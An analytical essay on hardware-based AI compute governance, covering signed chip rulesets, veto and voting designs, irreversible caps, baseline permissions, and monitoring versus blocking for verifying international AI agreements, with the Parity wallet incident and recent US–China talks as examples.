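With the middle setting, any two blocs can threaten the third with a shutdown or cheat together at its expense. A larger group is safer, because with nine approvers and a threshold of five, five would have to act together to do either. But all nine would then have to agree on every new rule.

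Attestation is another defence against secret extensions. The blocs could require each other's chips to report which version they are running, and rollback protection would stop a chip on version 8 from returning to version 7. This works only for chips that the blocs know about. A could claim that a shipment was lost on its way to a data centre and run those chips on version 7.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's private key inside a separate guarantee processor, which would number everything it signed and would not sign two conflicting documents. They leave the details to future research, and some look awkward. A prudent government would keep a spare copy of its key in case of fire or theft, but two devices with the same key could each sign a different document under the same number. The government would also physically possess the device meant to restrain it.

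Rollback protection also creates a problem, because it gives an advantage to the bloc that updates last. A chip can't return to version 7 after installing version 8, so if B and C update on 1 June and A waits until the 30th, then for a month A is the only bloc that can exceed the new limit. A hundred thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would complete about 10²⁶ operations in that month, which is a full training run under the old limit. Removing rollback protection would be no better, because A could then install version 8, prove that it had done so, and switch back.

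The expiry date limits the damage, since A must update or shut down by the end of June. But every bloc can foresee the advantage of waiting, so each has a reason to delay until the last day. For voluntary commitments, Petrie and colleagues suggest that the parties take turns, each binding some of its chips at a time. The blocs could install updates the same way. They could also write a start date into version 8, so that the lower limit took effect on every chip on 1 July, even if the owner installed the update earlier. Neither method helps much in an emergency, when the new rule has to stop something at once.

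### Unanimity or weighted votes

The parties could give each state a number of votes and pass new rules by supermajority, instead of requiring every approver to sign. Aarne and Petrie think even some large companies might have the leverage to negotiate a vote. But they doubt that a major power would let the others outvote it, because nothing in the mechanism can guarantee that the rules will be neutral. A coalition could slow down a type of chip or model that one country mainly uses, either because of a political quarrel or to force that country to share its technology.

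Each major power would therefore insist on enough votes to block a rule by itself, *n* − *k* + 1, or 26 if there are 100 votes and a rule needs 75. Suppose that three blocs get 26 votes each and a group of small states shares the remaining 22. If one bloc refuses a rule, the rest have only 74 votes and the rule fails. If all the small states refuse, the three blocs have 78 and it passes. The small states' votes can never change the result, so a rule still needs only the unanimous approval of the three blocs. Small states would do better as a single collective approver, which Aarne and Petrie suggest as a way to persuade them to join. That would give them a veto, but every new rule would then need one more party's consent.

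Letting a supermajority overrule a single power could prevent a leading state from vetoing every rule that threatened its lead. Aarne and Petrie think states might accept this if they were unsure enough which of them the others would overrule. There may be little such uncertainty in AI, because everyone can already see which countries are ahead.

### Who sets the level of safety

Under unanimity, a new restriction passes only if every approver thinks the risk justifies it. Aarne and Petrie conclude that the approver most willing to take risks largely determines how strict the rules are. Suppose A wants to limit training runs to 10²⁵ operations, B to 3 × 10²⁵ and C to 10²⁶, and each prefers a limit closer to its own. If the current limit is 3 × 10²⁶, all three will agree to reduce it to 10²⁶, but C will veto anything lower. A majority vote would lower it to B's figure. Adding approvers can't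 make tightening easier, because C keeps its veto, and it makes tightening harder if a new member tolerates more risk than C.

This result depends on where the rules start. If the first ruleset allowed only 10²⁴ operations, all three would agree to raise the limit to 10²⁵, and A would veto anything higher. Unanimity protects the rule already in force, so it favours the risk-tolerant if the parties begin with few restrictions and add more as they learn about the dangers. Most people expect an AI agreement to develop this way.

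If talks fail and a majority can extend the current ruleset, the existing limit stays in place, which suits C. If nobody can extend it, the chips stop working. C then has to choose between A's limit and no training, and if A can tolerate a shutdown better than C, A can hold out for 10²⁵. So letting a majority extend the ruleset protects the industry from hostage-taking but also takes away much of the cautious bloc's bargaining power.

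### The case for a veto

Some people might want to give the cautious bloc that power, a view Aarne and Petrie set out alongside their own preferred design. On this view, AI development could affect everyone and might even threaten humanity's survival, so perhaps it should go ahead only if all the major stakeholders consent. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly presents expiring licences as a "pause button" that governments or international bodies could use to halt development on chips already in use.

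A mutual veto could also help preserve the balance of power. Aarne and Petrie describe a system in which each bloc can disable much of the others' AI computing capacity. They would not expect any bloc to do this regularly, but a state that was falling behind could threaten to do it unless the leader slowed down or shared its technology. They call this a less explosive version of a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in which states deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

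A shutdown would be easier to tolerate if it stopped AI research but left hospitals and banks running. Aarne and Petrie suggest applying the veto only to research chips. Deployment chips, which run finished models for users, would fall back on a permanent minimum set of permissions. But finished models also do research. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state could use its deployment capacity to run AI systems that look for better training methods. A chip would have to distinguish a model writing software for a bank from one helping to design its successor. If it couldn't, the veto would either leave much AI research untouched or affect hospitals and banks too.

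### Fixed rules and discretionary licences

A ruleset normally applies equally to every chip. Petrie and colleagues contrast it with discretionary enforcement, in which an authority can grant or refuse permission to particular users. A new ruleset can be one file for all chips, so the authorities that sign it can't approve it for B's data centres and withhold it from C's. The licence described in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), however, names a single chip, the number of clock cycles it may run, and an identification number that prevents reuse. Whoever signs such licences can stop one data centre by withholding them while another keeps running.

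Discretion would help with the shipment that A reported lost. If nobody renews the missing chips' licences, the chips stop working, and the other blocs have less reason to suspect a secret data centre. To reassure them fully, A would have to prove that nobody had issued new licences, which is hard.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence could need a signature from only one of several major states. No one's chips would then stop unless all of those states agreed, which guards against abuse. But each state could keep licensing its own chips indefinitely, so the licence would not bind any of them. If every state had to sign, the licence would bind them all, but any one of them could switch off the others' chips.

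Governments would also find it harder to sign licences jointly than to sign rules. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes the design with thousands of licence-checking circuits on each chip, where every circuit needs its own licence. One calculation in the paper assumes a million chips, a thousand circuits per chip and two licences per circuit per day, which makes two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Officials could meet four times a year to approve a ruleset, but computers would have to sign these licences automatically, following instructions agreed in advance. The signing keys would probably have to stay online, where attackers can reach them more easily. Petrie recommends dividing control of the keys among several independent parties but leaves open who should decide which chips get a licence.

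*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* makes verification depend on whether "a trusted authority" controls renewals, and rival powers have no such authority. With a fixed ruleset, states don't need an authority to judge each case, but they do have to agree on rules precise enough for a chip to apply. Aarne and Petrie expect that some dangers will be too hard to define this precisely, at least at first. They suggest that the ruleset could prohibit the most dangerous kinds of training outright, while states share verifiable results of safety tests on other powerful models.

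## The case for limits that no later vote can undo

A group of approvers that can pass any rule can also repeal any rule. Suppose blocs A, B and C sign a ruleset that lowers the limit on training runs from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵. Four years later, all three have new governments that want faster growth, and they sign another ruleset that raises the limit again. The chips accept the change because the signatures are valid. Each bloc's veto protects it from the other two, but no bloc is protected if all three change their minds.

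The approvers could also agree on something abusive, such as making every chip report what its users run, and a quorum does little to protect people who have no vote. As a possible safeguard, Aarne and Petrie suggest limiting in advance what future rules may contain.

A limit that no later vote can undo would have to bind the approvers as well as the chip's owner. The flexHEG proposal discusses several kinds as options to weigh, without advocating all of them, and its basic configuration contains none.

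### A set that can only shrink

At any moment, a chip would accept a certain set of rulesets if the right parties signed them. Under irreversible narrowing, rulesets can be removed from that set but never added. An ordinary quorum never narrows the set, because it can still pass a lax rule after passing a strict one.

A chip might start with a cap of 10²⁶ operations per training run and accept only lower caps after that. In this example, the three blocs cut the cap to 3 × 10²⁵ in the first year and to 10²⁵ in the third. Their successors later sign a ruleset with a cap of 2 × 10²⁵. The chip verifies all three signatures but rejects the update because the new cap is above 10²⁵, and it will reject any later attempt to raise the cap for the same reason.

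A chip could also start with a cap of 10²⁵ and accept only higher ones. Each update would still narrow the range of caps it could later adopt, but its owner could do more. The buyer would know at purchase the strictest cap the chip would ever impose. Such a chip would therefore protect users from future restrictions, whereas one that accepts only lower caps would protect rivals from future relaxation.

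Aarne and Petrie use "ratchet" for rules that may only loosen. In the 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues used it for the opposite worry, that forced updates could make rules ever more intrusive.

A cap that can only be tightened helps states with no vote more than it helps a bloc with a veto. The bloc can already block any loosening it dislikes, though the cap still protects it against its own later governments and against a thief who steals enough keys to sign a looser rule. Without the cap, states with no vote have no defence against a joint decision by the voting powers to loosen the limits.

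If a cap can only be tightened, anyone who obtained the required signatures once could set it to zero, and nobody could raise it later, even with new signatures. Such a cap needs a minimum value that nobody can lower.

### Which rules a chip can compare

A chip can check that one number is smaller than another, or that every entry on a new list of permitted programs was on the old list. But a ruleset is normally a program, and no general method can decide whether one program permits less than another.

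Suppose the old ruleset forbids a certain kind of job. The new one runs an unrelated program for as many steps as the job has operations, and permits the job if the program has finished by then. The new ruleset is as strict as the old one only if that program never finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will finish, and Rice's theorem extends his result to all non-trivial questions about what programs compute. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) applies the theorem to AI governance and concludes that designers must either restrict what programs can express or accept a check that sometimes errs.

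A designer who only needs to guarantee the direction of change can get around this by having the chip keep the old ruleset and add the new one as a second filter. If a job must pass both, the combined rules can't be looser than the old ones, whatever the new program does, as long as it can't interfere with the old one. To ensure the rules never get stricter, the chip can instead allow any job that passes either filter. The drawback is that the chip has to keep every old filter, including any bugs.

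Aarne and Petrie describe an easier way to allow only loosening, which is never to force owners to update. Owners will then install only the updates that benefit them, so they make the comparison that the chip can't. This doesn't work for tightening, because few owners would choose it. The owner's rivals could judge the updates instead, but that would give them a veto, which their successors could use differently.

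### Parts that change only once

A later update can raise a cap set in ordinary firmware, even if the firmware includes an instruction that the cap may never rise, because the update can also delete that instruction. Petrie and Aarne note that a commitment never to deploy certain updates requires some part of the guarantee logic to be unmodifiable.

Rollback protection uses a counter that can only rise to stop the chip's owner from reinstalling old firmware. The approvers can still undo a limit, because they can copy the old rules into a new file, give it a higher version number and sign it.

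One-time fuses can store a number that the approvers can't reset. Each fuse is a tiny link that a pulse of current permanently breaks. Suppose a chip has twenty fuses, and blowing each one lowers the cap by about a fifth. If the cap starts at 10²⁶, it falls to 10²⁵ after ten fuses and 10²⁴ after twenty. It can't fall any further because no fuses are left.

The 2024 interim report proposes similar parts for a related purpose, disabling a chip when someone tries to open it. It favours antifuses because an attacker can't reset them by depositing electrons, but it leaves open whether an automated ion beam could repair them quickly.

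The fuses protect only the cap itself. Firmware still counts the operations, and approvers who can replace that firmware can install a version that counts one operation in ten. The chips could then run jobs of 10²⁶ operations under a cap of 10²⁵. To prevent this, designers would have to put the counting code and the definition of a training run into read-only memory, where a mistake in either could not be fixed for the life of the chip.

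If the chip required one set of keys to lower the cap and another to raise it, the approvers could also publicly destroy the keys for raising it. But they couldn't prove that no copy survived, and an attack on the signature scheme could recover the destroyed keys anyway. A chip with no procedure for raising the cap would be safer.

Governments already use one crude fixed limit. US export controls restrict the total processing performance of chips sold to certain regions, whatever the buyer wants to run. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) points out that such a limit does not help people who want to run frontier AI models at full speed and slow the chip only when necessary.

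### A floor under every future ruleset

A baseline ruleset is a permanent minimum set of permissions that the chip can fall back on even if its licence or current ruleset expires. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights because it would prevent the approvers from, for example, banning a small model everywhere.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that the baseline could allow any computation on a small cluster of chips, provided that the cluster's outside connection is too slow for it to work as part of a larger one. They argue that restricting such small amounts of computing is mostly futile, since a malicious user could find ungoverned chips elsewhere. Sixty-four chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take about 15 months to complete 10²⁴ operations. A thousand such chips would complete 10²⁵ in under ten months, so a generous baseline could undermine a strict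 cap. Petrie and Aarne observe that a very strict baseline would be almost the same as having none.

The baseline could also include specific workloads that an authority has signed as permanently safe, such as a common scientific simulation or a particular model running with particular safeguards. If these covered most popular models, data centres that serve users could operate on the baseline alone, and only developers would need a licence. But people may not discover how dangerous a model is until long after its release, and by then nobody could withdraw the permission. A state that could sign its own workloads could also exempt itself from the agreement.

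With a good enough baseline, the approvers might not need a way to extend an expiring ruleset, because ordinary services would keep running if talks failed. A state that lost a vote could fall back on the baseline instead of accepting the new rule. Aarne and Petrie doubt that this would satisfy a major power, since the baseline would still shut it out of frontier research. They also expect baseline rulesets to be very difficult to build into early versions of the technology.

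### Rules about future rules

The approvers could go further and restrict what later rulesets can contain. A simple case is the agreed range within which a smaller majority may adjust a number. If the factory fixes that range in read-only memory, no majority, however large, can go outside it.

Aarne and Petrie think that rules about future rules could make majority voting acceptable to states that would otherwise demand a veto. Such rules are hard to write precisely enough. Their example is a ban on rulesets that advantage or disadvantage particular states. A chip could reject any ruleset file that contains a country's name, but a rule that slows down every chip with a certain amount of memory could cripple one country's industry without naming it. Whether a rule is fair depends on who owns which chips, and the chip has no reliable information about that.

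Rules that can only be loosened are more practical. But Aarne and Petrie consider them unreasonable in many cases, because governments would usually want to add restrictions as evidence of danger emerged. Such rules would also prevent governments from introducing new kinds of control later, such as licences.

In the exception they imagine, a major accident convinces governments that advanced AI is dangerous but leaves them unsure how dangerous. Governments pause frontier research. Manufacturers then produce chips that block every workload above a moderate size, and later updates add exceptions for work that proves safe. The first of these chips go to data centres that run approved models, and research moves onto them gradually. Updates are optional, but research chips could block the transfer of an advanced model to any chip not verified to be running newer firmware.

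### A small working example

A locked ruleset of this kind already exists in software, for a different purpose. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for organisations that want to compute on each other's data without trusting each other, such as hospitals that need to combine patient records. The prototype uses a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that the operator of the physical machine can't read it.

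The participants first agree on a Commitment Manifest, a file that lists who they are, which programs will run, what data each program may read and who receives the results. One participant sends the file to a supervising program inside the virtual machine, and that program locks the manifest. It rejects any second manifest and has no procedure for voting on a change. The processor signs a report on the software running in the machine, and the supervising program signs the manifest with a key tied to that report. Each participant can check the report and the manifest before sending any data. Changing the manifest requires a full reset, which erases the data.

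The supervising program compares the outside resources that a participant's code requests with a list in the manifest, and rejects the code if they don't match. It doesn't try to work out what the code will do. A computer can always compare two lists, but a dishonest program could pass this check and still hide secret data inside an output that the manifest allows.

Thijsman and colleagues contrast their design with Microsoft's Azure Confidential Clean Rooms, where participants can change the governing specification by consensus or an administrative vote. They argue that a specification that can be amended offers no definite guarantee about future behaviour.

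The prototype's lock lasts only until the virtual machine restarts, and the operator can force a restart at any time. That is harmless here because the restart also destroys the data the lock protects. The owner of an AI chip, however, would welcome a restart that cleared the rules, so a chip would need a lock that survives a loss of power, such as a blown fuse. Nobody has formally audited the prototype, and it also doesn't verify the identity of the participants who submit code and data.

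### When permanence is worth the cost

Petrie and Aarne say a major downside of any fallback version is that its code is permanent, so nobody could repair a security hole in it without the users' cooperation. An owner who wanted to exploit the hole could let the current ruleset expire and wait for the chip to revert to the flawed version.

Progress in AI also makes fixed thresholds less effective. Ansari notes that developers can make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each question, or train a cheaper model by reusing an existing one. Adapting a model typically takes less than 1% of the computation used to train it. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, that is less than 10²⁴, so a baseline that always allowed 10²⁴ operations would let anyone with a copy of the largest permitted model adapt it, perhaps to remove its safeguards.

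Suppose that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. A run of 10²⁵ operations would then match today's 10²⁶ in a little over three years, and a run of 10²⁴ would match it in under seven. Approvers could keep pace by lowering a tightening-only cap until it reached its floor, but they could not lower a loosening-only cap or change a permanent baseline.

In reply to critics of computing limits, Aarne and Petrie argue that more efficient methods also help the developers with the most chips. Those developers should therefore stay ahead, and can use their stronger models to build defences. An international scheme would then need to govern only the frontier as it moves. This is a reasonable defence of limits that states can revise, but it weakens the case for making any particular limit permanent.

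Some simple arithmetic shows when permanence might still be worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that the danger behind a limit is real, and *r* the chance that later approvers would lift the limit even if it is. Each year without a necessary limit does harm *H*, and each year under an unnecessary one costs *L*. If later approvers would always lift an unnecessary limit, a permanent one is better only when

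*p* × *r* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *L*.

If the danger has a 50% chance of being real, and there is a 10% chance that later approvers would wrongly lift the limit, *H* must be more than ten times *L* for a permanent limit to be the better choice. If the danger is 90% likely, *H* need only be slightly larger than *L*. Permanence therefore suits the rules that people are surest about. It also suits rules against catastrophes, where *H* may be so large that the other numbers hardly matter.

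Permanence makes agreement harder too. A bloc that would accept a cap of 10²⁵ for a year might refuse any permanent cap below 10²⁶. The permanent rule might then be much looser than a renewable one.

### The Parity wallets

In November 2017, one user of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum permanently froze 587 wallets belonging to other people. The wallets held 513,774 ether, the network's currency. Early estimates put the loss at almost $300 million, but Vice reported that the wallets' developer, Parity Technologies, later estimated it at closer to $150 million.

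These were multisignature wallets, which release money only when several owners sign. Each wallet was a small program that relied on one shared program, called a library, to carry out its transactions. Parity had introduced the library in July, after a thief exploited an earlier version of the wallet. Hacking Distributed's *An In-Depth Look at the Parity Multisig Bug* (2017) reports that the thief stole 153,037 ether from three wallets.

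Parity never ran the new library's set-up function, which would have given the library an owner. Proskauer, a law firm, says that someone pointed this out in early August and recommended running the function. According to Sophos, a security company, Parity treated the advice as a suggested enhancement and left it for a later update. On 6 November a user called devops199 ran the function, became the library's owner and triggered its self-destruct command. The wallets' owners still had their keys and could still sign, but the code that acted on their signatures no longer existed. They couldn't switch to a new library because each wallet had the old one's address written permanently into its code.

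As a researcher explained to Fortune (2017), the only remedy was a hard fork, in which the network's users adopt new software that changes its record. Ethereum's users had done this in 2016 to reverse another large theft. The minority who objected kept the original record, now called Ethereum Classic. This time, Parity suggested letting developers replace destroyed programs. Hacking Distributed's *Parity Proposals’ Potential Problems* (2017) examined the security risks of doing so, which arise because other programs may rely on a destroyed one staying destroyed. A narrower proposal in April 2018, *EIP-999*, would have restored only this library, in a repaired form. Bitcoinist reported 330 votes against, 300 in favour and 9 neutral, and no fork followed.

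Requiring several signatures didn't help because the flaw was in code that all the wallets shared. The read-only code in an AI chip would carry the same risk, because every ruleset would depend on it no matter how many states had signed. A flaw there could release every chip from the agreement or disable them all, and the approvers could not fix it by signing an update.

Replacing the chips would be the equivalent of a hard fork, and owners do that regularly anyway. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that a generation of AI chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next generation is launched. A limit built into silicon would therefore matter at the frontier for only a few years. A mistaken limit would not last long, but to maintain the commitment, states would have to agree to build the same limit into each new generation,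 and any state that could make its own chips could decline.

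## The case for monitoring compliance and leaving enforcement to states

AI chips can support a credible promise without blocking any computation, provided that rivals would notice a breach in time to punish it. On this view, the chips only need to help show what they have run, and governments decide how to respond to a violation.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states comply with their nuclear non-proliferation obligations, but it mainly reports apparent violations to the UN Security Council and leaves the response to states. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) apply the same division of work to AI in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The possible responses they list include suspending one's own compliance, sanctions, export controls, and cyber or military attacks. All of these hurt both sides, so ideally the threat alone would deter violations.

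Monitoring avoids some of the dangers of jointly held keys. A bloc can't stop its rivals' data centres by withholding a signature if the chips don't need one. A fault in a monitoring device might cause a false alarm, but it wouldn't shut down a hospital's computers. But monitoring relies on governments being willing to punish violators.

### Why states refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, apply Fearon's puzzle about war to arms races. They argue that the fear of secret cheating only partly explains why states rarely agree to limit weapons, because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. But inspectors who check a military base for banned weapons also learn how to attack the base.

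In their model, state A watches state B, which can secretly try to arm. An attempt costs B an amount *k* and succeeds with probability λ in each period. If it fails, A detects it with probability τ. When the near future matters almost as much as the present, B will keep a deal only if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*.

Here *S* is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, which A can use to reward B for complying. *G* is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than under punishment. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what B can expect to gain.

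If *S* = 10, *G* = 40 and *k* = 1, A must detect at least 22% of failed attempts to deter B when an attempt has a 10% chance of success, and at least 63% when the chance is 20%. Faster arming makes success more likely, so A must detect a larger share of failed attempts if B can arm quickly.

But close monitoring also improves A's chances in a war. Beyond some level, A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If A needs to detect 63% of attempts to violate the deal, but B is safe only if A detects no more than 50%, no deal is possible. A monitoring method that revealed less about B might raise B's limit to 80% and make a deal possible.

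Iraq, their most striking case, had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other countries, and this failure contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period covered large warships, which states could count through espionage.

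AI looks like a hard case by Coe and Vaynman's criteria. They expect the trade-off to be worst where a banned activity resembles a permitted one and takes place near other secrets. The same chips can train permitted and forbidden models, and they hold the models and code that a rival would most like to steal. Private companies own many of the data centres, which helps because civilian sites usually contain fewer military secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls the trade-off the central political challenge for some of the agreements it examines.

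### Checking a computation without seeing it

Harack and colleagues propose using cryptography to reduce the trade-off. As a data centre runs a job, trusted hardware computes hashes of the code, data and model. The state hands over these hashes, known as cryptographic commitments, which don't reveal what was hashed.

The two states also build and guard a neutral data centre together. The state under inspection encrypts the real files and sends them there. The centre checks them against the hashes, runs tests on them and releases only the results. The other state can keep the tests secret so that nobody can prepare for them.

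A state might worry that a rival's secret tests would copy its model. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting each test to a very small output, such as pass or fail. A thousand such answers contain at most 125 bytes, while a frontier model can take up terabytes. This limit protects the model, but 125 bytes is still enough to leak an encryption key or some important settings from a training recipe.

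The hashes could come from confidential computing features already built into leading AI chips, which let several parties run an agreed program on data none of them can see. They could also come from new network equipment that hashes all traffic between chips. Harack and colleagues think states could use both, so that a flaw in one would not undermine the whole system.

Britain's AI Security Institute has already run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But those partners were cooperating, and Baker and colleagues expect a determined attacker could hack current versions of the technology.

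Cryptography also can't hide the data centres themselves. A list of their locations could serve as a list of targets, although Baker and colleagues point out that the same risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI data centres away from advanced military equipment, so that inspectors see less of it.

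### What the main proposals rely on

For Baker and colleagues, verification has to establish whether the state ran the jobs it declared, whether those jobs followed the rules, whether they account for all the computing in its known data centres, and whether it has any hidden data centres. A sensible violator will cheat wherever detection is least likely. If inspectors have a 90% chance of detecting a breach on three of these points and a 20% chance on the fourth, they have only about a 20% chance of catching such a violator.

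They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions:

| Layer | How it could reveal a breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record what they run | States may not trust the suppliers, and may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices compare the traffic between chips with the declared jobs | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chip |
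| Analog sensors | Power use shows how hard the chips worked, and trusted computers rerun parts of declared jobs | Some technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Everyone involved may be loyal |
| Interviews | Staff give inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages expose a secret project | Other countries can't easily confirm the findings |

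The flexHEG appears here as a kind of network tap.

Several weak layers can together make detection likely. If each of the six had an independent 30% chance of exposing a breach, the chance that at least one would do so is 88%. But Baker and colleagues think violators could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The other three alone would have only a 66% chance of exposing a breach, and less if a government could intimidate its whole workforce.

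Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could within a few years with a serious effort. The researchers see little prospect of verifying detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons. They prefer to put new monitoring equipment outside the AI chip, because nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, and new chips would take years to replace the old ones. Rivals could build simpler devices together in older factories and perhaps install them after several months of focused work. That estimate looks optimistic, since the researchers also say that the difficulty, cost and timing of the network equipment are largely unknown.

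The most detailed draft treaty relies more on people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The treaty's authorities would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The limit is low enough that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, exceeds it. People could keep using existing models.

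States would have to move their AI chips into monitored facilities. Nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside those facilities. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, a 16-chip cluster would need 18 days to complete 10²² operations and about five years to reach the ban at 10²⁴.

Under the draft agreement, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Tamper-resistant controls on the chips could later reduce the number of inspections and allow more kinds of work. The United States and China would lead the agreement and could each verify it independently, so neither would have to trust an international agency. But Coe and Vaynman expect states to refuse monitoring such as permanent foreign inspection. The draft also acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information,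 but argues that the danger of superintelligence justifies this risk, so the plan depends on governments coming to share that view.

### How many proposals leave out blocking

Few detailed proposals rely on monitoring alone. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals, including the three above. Seven include on-site inspectors. Four include kill switches, four require an authority's approval before training, and three include offline licensing, a form of operating licence. Six include at least one of these last three controls, while the proposal by Baker and colleagues and a 2024 paper by Wasil and colleagues include none.

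Approval before training does not have to involve the chip, because an inspector can report an unapproved run. Excluding this requirement does not change the total of six proposals, since each also includes a kill switch or offline licensing.

The count is better evidence of which measures researchers consider than of which they recommend. One of the eight sources is a catalogue of up to a hundred measures, and Harack and colleagues treat enforcement as something negotiators can choose to build into an agreement. The proposals also share authors. Aaron Scher, for example, worked on three.

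Koopmanschap and Barten see cutting the power to a monitored facility as a simpler last resort. This works with any chip, but the facility is in the state that may be cheating. If that state's government refused to cut the power, the inspectors could only report the refusal.

### Evidence of tampering

A chip that blocks forbidden work has to withstand an owner who can take it to a laboratory, while one that only monitors can meet a lower standard, as long as any attack on it leaves traces. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim for this tamper-evident standard, which nuclear inspectors already use, because no device can be perfectly tamper-proof.

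The argument depends on who the attackers are. Companies trying to avoid fees or reports would mostly look for firmware flaws, which existing protections can in principle handle. Well-funded groups outside government might extract a chip's keys by measuring its power use, or disrupt a licence check with a sudden change in voltage. Against both groups, the hardware only has to make cheating more expensive than complying.

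States have laboratories that can open and rewire a chip. Ansari accepts that states could defeat individual chips this way but considers it economically implausible for thousands. Inspectors could also find the damage by cutting open suspect chips, or notice that some chips were missing from a register.

A backdoor added at the factory is a more serious threat, because it would affect a whole production run without breaking any seals. Tamper evidence is also useless if inspectors can't look for it. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors do. That would discourage refusals, but it could also punish a state that, like Iraq, was hiding something else.

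Ansari does not conclude that states should give up blocking, and in the same survey rates hardware off-switches as a strong fit for a multilateral treaty. Ansari also warns against relying too heavily on the nuclear comparison, since chips emit no radiation for border guards to detect and the non-proliferation system took decades to build.

### A breach too fast to punish

The main objection to monitoring, which is also the argument for blocking, is that a violator might pull too far ahead for anyone to punish it. Supporters of monitoring can reply that if detection takes only hours, a breach would have to succeed within hours, or at least before rivals could act. Training takes much longer than a few hours. A hundred thousand chips that need about a month for a run of 10²⁶ operations would complete less than 1% of it in six hours. They could pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ in about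 seven hours, but models at least that large are already in public use. Even after a much longer run, the state would need time to turn its new model into power.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, if monitoring is perfect and reveals nothing except compliance, a deal is worth making even when B can arm quickly and A can respond only slowly. Both speeds would be the same without a deal, so A loses nothing by signing. In practice, A could lose something if it had closed laboratories because of the deal and needed longer than B to reopen them. A deal can also be better than none but worse than one in which chips block the breach.

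The reply about hours is also weaker for breaches that involve no training. A state that already had a dangerous model could copy it onto chips in approved data centres and use it for forbidden work. Nobody knows how soon the state would benefit.

Governments might not act within hours either. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence in steps, starting with a request for clarification, then moving to investigations and more intrusive checks, and finally to temporary shutdowns or partial penalties. These steps could take weeks. Harack and colleagues add that states may want checks to lag behind the work being checked to protect their secrets, and each day of delay gives a violator another day's head start. To deter a fast breach, states would probably need near-continuous reports and responses agreed in advance.

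### What Washington and Beijing have said

The United States and China have discussed AI several times since September 2026, but the steps they have announced fall well short of verification. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents, but he left chip export controls out of the offer, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, quoted him as wanting more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world".

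At the Washington summit, President Xi called for safeguards while President Trump resisted new curbs (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). Both governments then confirmed that they would set up a channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

In November, Bessent said the United States and China would also share methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened restrictions on chip exports to China just before the meeting.

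None of these steps would let either government check what the other's data centres are running. An incident channel depends on each state reporting its own problems, and a state that broke an agreement on purpose would have no reason to report the breach. Sharing test methods may be more useful in the long run, because testing models in a neutral data centre would only work if both sides accepted the tests.

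## The case against outside control built into chips

On 31 July 2025, more than a year before these talks, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over "backdoor security risks" in the H20, an AI chip Nvidia sold there. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system for someone other than its owner. In a statement quoted by TRT World, the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips contained mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. It also pointed to US lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips.

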